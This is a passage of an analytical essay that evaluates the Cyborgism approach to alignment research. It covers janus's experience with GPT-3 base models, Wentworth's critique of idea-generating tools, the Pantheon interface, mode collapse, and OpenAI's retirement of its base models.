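The trials of AI assistance tested other ways of working, so the main evidence that Cyborgism helps alignment research is janus's account in an appendix to *Cyborgism*. janus discovered GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and used it intensively for about six months before turning to other things. janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for janus's alignment research, because the model was too weak and because it is hard to contribute to the field at all.

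janus had tried it on real research. GPT-3 drafted forum posts from outlines, and janus used it to look for new ways of framing problems and to argue with simulated alignment researchers. It was good at inventing fairly coherent proposals for training AI with feedback, and at naming the concepts in them. It wasn't strong enough to help much with formalising ideas, though janus expected the next models to be.

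Most of the benefit was indirect. janus learned how language models behave, which led to the early write-up of chain-of-thought prompting and to the ideas in *Simulators*, janus's essay on base models. GPT-3 helped little with writing that essay. janus also attributed noticing mode collapse to the long sessions, and argued that people with this much practice would be the best overseers of AI because they would notice when a model did something unexpected.

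janus was enthusiastic about the method, so the report that it brought little direct benefit is easy to believe. The indirect benefits are probably real too, but it's unclear how much of them came from the method. janus spent a great deal of time with a new kind of model that few people understood, and someone who spent the same time with a plain text box might have learned many of the same things. Later users can also read about chain-of-thought prompting instead of having to discover it themselves.

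The account contains one rough before-and-after comparison. After a month or two, janus built an interface that showed up to a dozen continuations of a text at once. The writing improved so much that janus almost believed the game's operators had secretly installed a better model, which they hadn't. This is some evidence that choosing among continuations improves the results, but it concerns the quality of fiction, and janus, who judged that quality, had also had weeks of practice.

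Some people reported that heavy use affected them badly. One commenter, who had built a similar tool, described losing the barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned that users could lose sleep and be hurt by what generated characters say. janus recognised the experience, but found that seeing several continuations side by side made each one feel arbitrary and so less upsetting. janus thought only psychologically resilient people should work this way, which limits how many people in the field could adopt it.

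### Whether researchers lack ideas

In March 2023 John Wentworth argued that most people who planned to build AI tools for alignment research would build the wrong ones. One pitch he mocked was a program that lets a researcher use a language model to babble random ideas, which he said the field had no shortage of. Coding an experiment took him hours to days, but working out which experiment would be useful took weeks to months.

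janus's testimony gives Wentworth some support. A collaborator would suggest an idea, and janus would answer that GPT-3 had already suggested it days, weeks or months earlier. This became a running joke, and janus said it was basically true. So GPT-3 did produce ideas that a human researcher thought worth proposing. But it seems that some of them went unused until a person thought of them independently, in which case the shortage was of people who could tell which ideas were good.

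A commenter made a better case for babble. People tend to keep thinking in the same direction, and changing it takes effort. Text loosely related to the problem can help them do so, and unlike a colleague, a model is always available. The commenter thought Loom seemed well suited to this, but expected only a small gain and worried that researchers might start to prefer ideas that sound right over ideas that work. The commenter also said that speeding up alignment research with AI tools, including Cyborgism, didn't look very promising.

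Another reader objected that random search fails when an idea has to satisfy many constraints, and Wentworth agreed that nearly all random ideas would fail the known constraints. If a useful idea must meet ten independent constraints and a random idea has an even chance of meeting each, about one random idea in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) meets them all. If each idea takes 100 words to describe, a researcher reading 250 words a minute would need nearly seven hours on average to find one.

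Steering saves an enormous amount of reading if the researcher can check one constraint at a time. They generate continuations until one meets the first constraint, which takes two tries on average, then continue from that one to the next constraint. Meeting all ten takes about twenty tries, or eight minutes of reading. Real constraints are messier, and a paragraph is often too short to show whether an idea meets one. Still, this saving is why choosing at every branch works better than generating whole ideas blindly. Only someone who already knows the constraints can make those choices.

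Wentworth complained that tool builders usually don't know the constraints. He compared them to founders who want to sell equipment to biology laboratories but have never worked in one, and guessed that this inexperience makes a really useful product about ten times less likely. He suspected that many people turned to tools to avoid the hard problems, and advised tool builders to do alignment research themselves for a while and then build for a handful of specific researchers. One commenter thought the tenfold estimate was too pessimistic and guessed that inexperience makes success 30–80% less likely, since most of the research tools they could think of were general-purpose.

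janus built Loom for personal use, so it meets part of Wentworth's advice. Kees and janus also feared that builders who lost touch with their users would waste their time on useless tools. Training other researchers to use Loom would address Wentworth's concern only if those researchers already understood the hard problems.

LessWrong, a forum that hosts the Cyborgism proposal, promoted it with a note defending it. According to the note, a plan to build an AI that solves alignment "hides" the hard part, because someone still has to make that AI trustworthy. LessWrong argued that Cyborgism doesn't do this, and instead extends what people can think through, as a calculator does. This is a fair advantage over delegating alignment to an AI, but researchers still have to do the hard part, and Wentworth doubted that idea generators help with it. The calculator comparison is also generous, since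 nobody has to read a calculator's output sceptically.

### Pantheon and what followed

Kees and several collaborators released another tool from the Cyborgism project in July 2024. *Pantheon Interface* describes a program in which the user types their thoughts one at a time while AI characters, called daemons, add comments and questions. The AI is meant to prompt the person, which is close to the commenter's argument for babble. The makers had no particular use in mind. They found the program helpful for getting past an empty page and keeping a train of thought going, but reported no measurements.

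The daemons' makers had planned to use base models and spent a lot of time writing prompts for them. Some characters worked fairly well at first, but they always produced nonsense once given a real user's text, which looked nothing like the prompt. So the makers ran the daemons on a tuned model, GPT-4o by default. They used a base model only for the minor task of predicting the user's next thought, and called this far from the best way to use one.

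With the tuned model, the daemons had the opposite problem and got stuck giving the same canned responses. The makers therefore had each daemon brainstorm a long list of comments and keep a surprising one. One user who looked at the lists thought many of the discarded questions were better than the one kept. The makers had often thought the same, and called surprise a crude way to choose.

Pantheon's makers also published its code, after judging the possible harms fairly minimal. In 2023 Kees and janus had considered keeping their tools closed-source so that capabilities researchers couldn't use them. A program that comments on a user's notes is less worrying to release than a powerful research tool, but the decision to publish also suggests that Pantheon's makers didn't expect it to speed anyone up very much.

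They expected mostly to move on to other projects. Sofia Vanhanen, who answered users' technical questions about Pantheon, is now co-founder of Mosaic Labs and works on collective intelligence and new interfaces for language models. This work is close to Cyborgism's more speculative hope of linking people's thinking through shared models, though it needn't involve base models or alignment.

Cyborgism was always a small agenda. The November 2023 edition of an annual survey of AI safety research gave guesses of about six people working on it full time, against about thirty on OpenAI's plan to automate alignment research. The only critiques it listed were by Cyborgism's own authors. The 2024 edition linked to both the original proposal and Pantheon. The 2025 edition, produced by Arb Research, still linked to the proposal but had no entry for Cyborgism in its main categories of active research.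 It did have an entry for using existing models to improve and align further models, with 12 publications from that year.

The survey is weak evidence about whether the method works. It mostly covers published work, and Arb Research warns against inferring much about people's relevance from their omission. People may still use Loom privately and publish their results under another heading. But if the method had made alignment research several times faster, it would probably have attracted more people in three years.

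### Why varied output matters

janus gave two reasons for working almost entirely with base models. Selecting among branches needs randomness in the output, and most of janus's uses didn't fit the conversation between a user and an assistant that tuned models expect.

If one continuation in twenty is excellent, a user who generates twenty has a 64% chance of getting at least one excellent continuation, provided they are independent. If a tuned model returns essentially the same continuation twenty times, the chance stays at 5%. The user also has less control over the text's direction, because choosing among eight continuations provides at most one bit of direction when they contain only two distinct ideas, compared with up to three bits when all eight differ.

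In the 2026 essay *Guardian Angels*, the writer Gwern Branwen blames mode collapse, which makes tuned models repetitive, on the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Branwen says the problem has gradually eased since 2023 but doubts that it will ever go away completely, because GPT-3 seemed to understand Branwen's writing better in 2020 than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model is far more intelligent and had access to much more of that writing. This is one writer's impression, and Branwen has founded a startup to sell personalised models as the remedy. Branwen also says that OpenAI deliberately stops its chatbots from imitating particular writers, which could explain part of the difference.

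Branwen's methods suggest a way round the problem. Since about mid-2025, Branwen has had better results from chatbots by making them brainstorm many possibilities, criticise them in detail and revise repeatedly. Pantheon's daemons used a simpler version of this. A user can choose among twenty different ideas listed in one answer, even if a tuned model's answers to twenty separate requests would be nearly identical.

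A Cyborgist who switches to tuned models this way gives up part of the safety case, which relied on a model with no preferences of its own. A tuned model that brainstorms, criticises and revises before the user sees anything has already made many choices, all influenced by its training. If the worry about hidden preferences is right, access to base models matters even when tuned models offer enough variety.

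### OpenAI's withdrawal of its base models

None of the comments on *Cyborgism* mentions that researchers might lose access to base models. *The Compleat Cybornaut* raised the possibility in May 2023, after OpenAI had begun to withdraw these models. The dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's public list of retired models.

| Base model | Announcement | Shutdown | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
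| code-davinci-002 | 20 March 2023 | 23 March 2023, later 4 January 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (tuned) |
| davinci | 6 July 2023 | 4 January 2024 | davinci-002 (base) |
| davinci-002 | 26 September 2025 | 28 September 2026 | GPT-5.4 mini or GPT-5 mini (tuned) |

janus had named davinci and code-davinci-002 as typical of the models they used. OpenAI announced the end of code-davinci-002 within weeks of the proposal, with three days' notice. Some users evidently kept access after that, because OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure of the model on 2 June.

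In July 2023 OpenAI said it had no plans to publicly release new models through its Completions interface, which continues a text rather than answering chat messages. Davinci's replacement, davinci-002, was a base model and cost a tenth as much, at $2 per million tokens. But OpenAI's page for davinci-002 lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, before ChatGPT and janus's essay on simulators. OpenAI advised most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead.

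OpenAI also stopped new fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) of davinci-002 in October 2024. After that, users could no longer train one of OpenAI's base models on their own writing and past choices, which had been one of janus's main hopes for the method. In November 2026 OpenAI no longer listed davinci-002 among its upcoming shutdowns, as one would expect if the model had been shut down on schedule.

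OpenAI often retires tuned models too, but their users usually get a better one of the same kind. The suggested replacements for davinci-002 are both tuned, so someone who needs a base model has no successor to switch to. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a retired model, but an independent researcher probably couldn't afford it.

### Models that anyone can download

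Researchers can avoid this kind of withdrawal by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep. Some developers have published the base version along with the tuned one, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek with DeepSeek-V3. Others release only the tuned version, which doesn't help researchers who want a simulator.

*Guardian Angels* says open-weight models have historically been 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones, and the leading open-weight models may now be closer. But such comparisons usually concern tuned models. Developers can add a lot of skill after training the base model, especially at programming and mathematics, so a Cyborgist can't infer from a small gap between two tuned models how good the base versions are. Branwen found open-weight models even worse than proprietary chatbots for writing, because their developers had optimised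 them for benchmarks.

A base model a year behind the frontier in late 2026 is much stronger than GPT-3, which janus thought too weak to help directly. The loss of OpenAI's models therefore makes the method less convenient, but not impossible. Researchers have to run a large model themselves or find a company that will host it, and they can't expect base access to the best models.

Open weights also give researchers access to the inside of the network, which OpenAI's interface never did. Kees and janus wanted to show users how quickly a model settled on its prediction and whether it was attending to distant parts of the text or only to the last few words, both of which require this access. Researchers with the weights can also train the model on their own records without sending those records to a company, although Kees and janus warned that such training could turn into capabilities research.

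### Faults that tuning removes

Kees and janus said that alignment researchers needn't worry about the embarrassing outputs that lead companies to tune their models. A commenter objected that some of these outputs are bad because they show that the model has learned something false from its training data, as when it writes that men are doctors and women are nurses without playing a character who would say so. The commenter would hesitate to use such a model for research, and thought that much of the work on removing bias fixes errors that researchers should want fixed.

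The simulator view is a partial answer. A base model predicts documents, and many documents contain that stereotype, so the output can be an accurate prediction without being a claim about the world. A user who knows this can prompt for a better kind of document or discard the branch.

That works for a stereotype, which is easy to recognise, but less well for a mistaken assumption that runs through most existing writing on alignment. A base model will tend to repeat the assumption in many branches, and a user who shares it has no reason to prune them.
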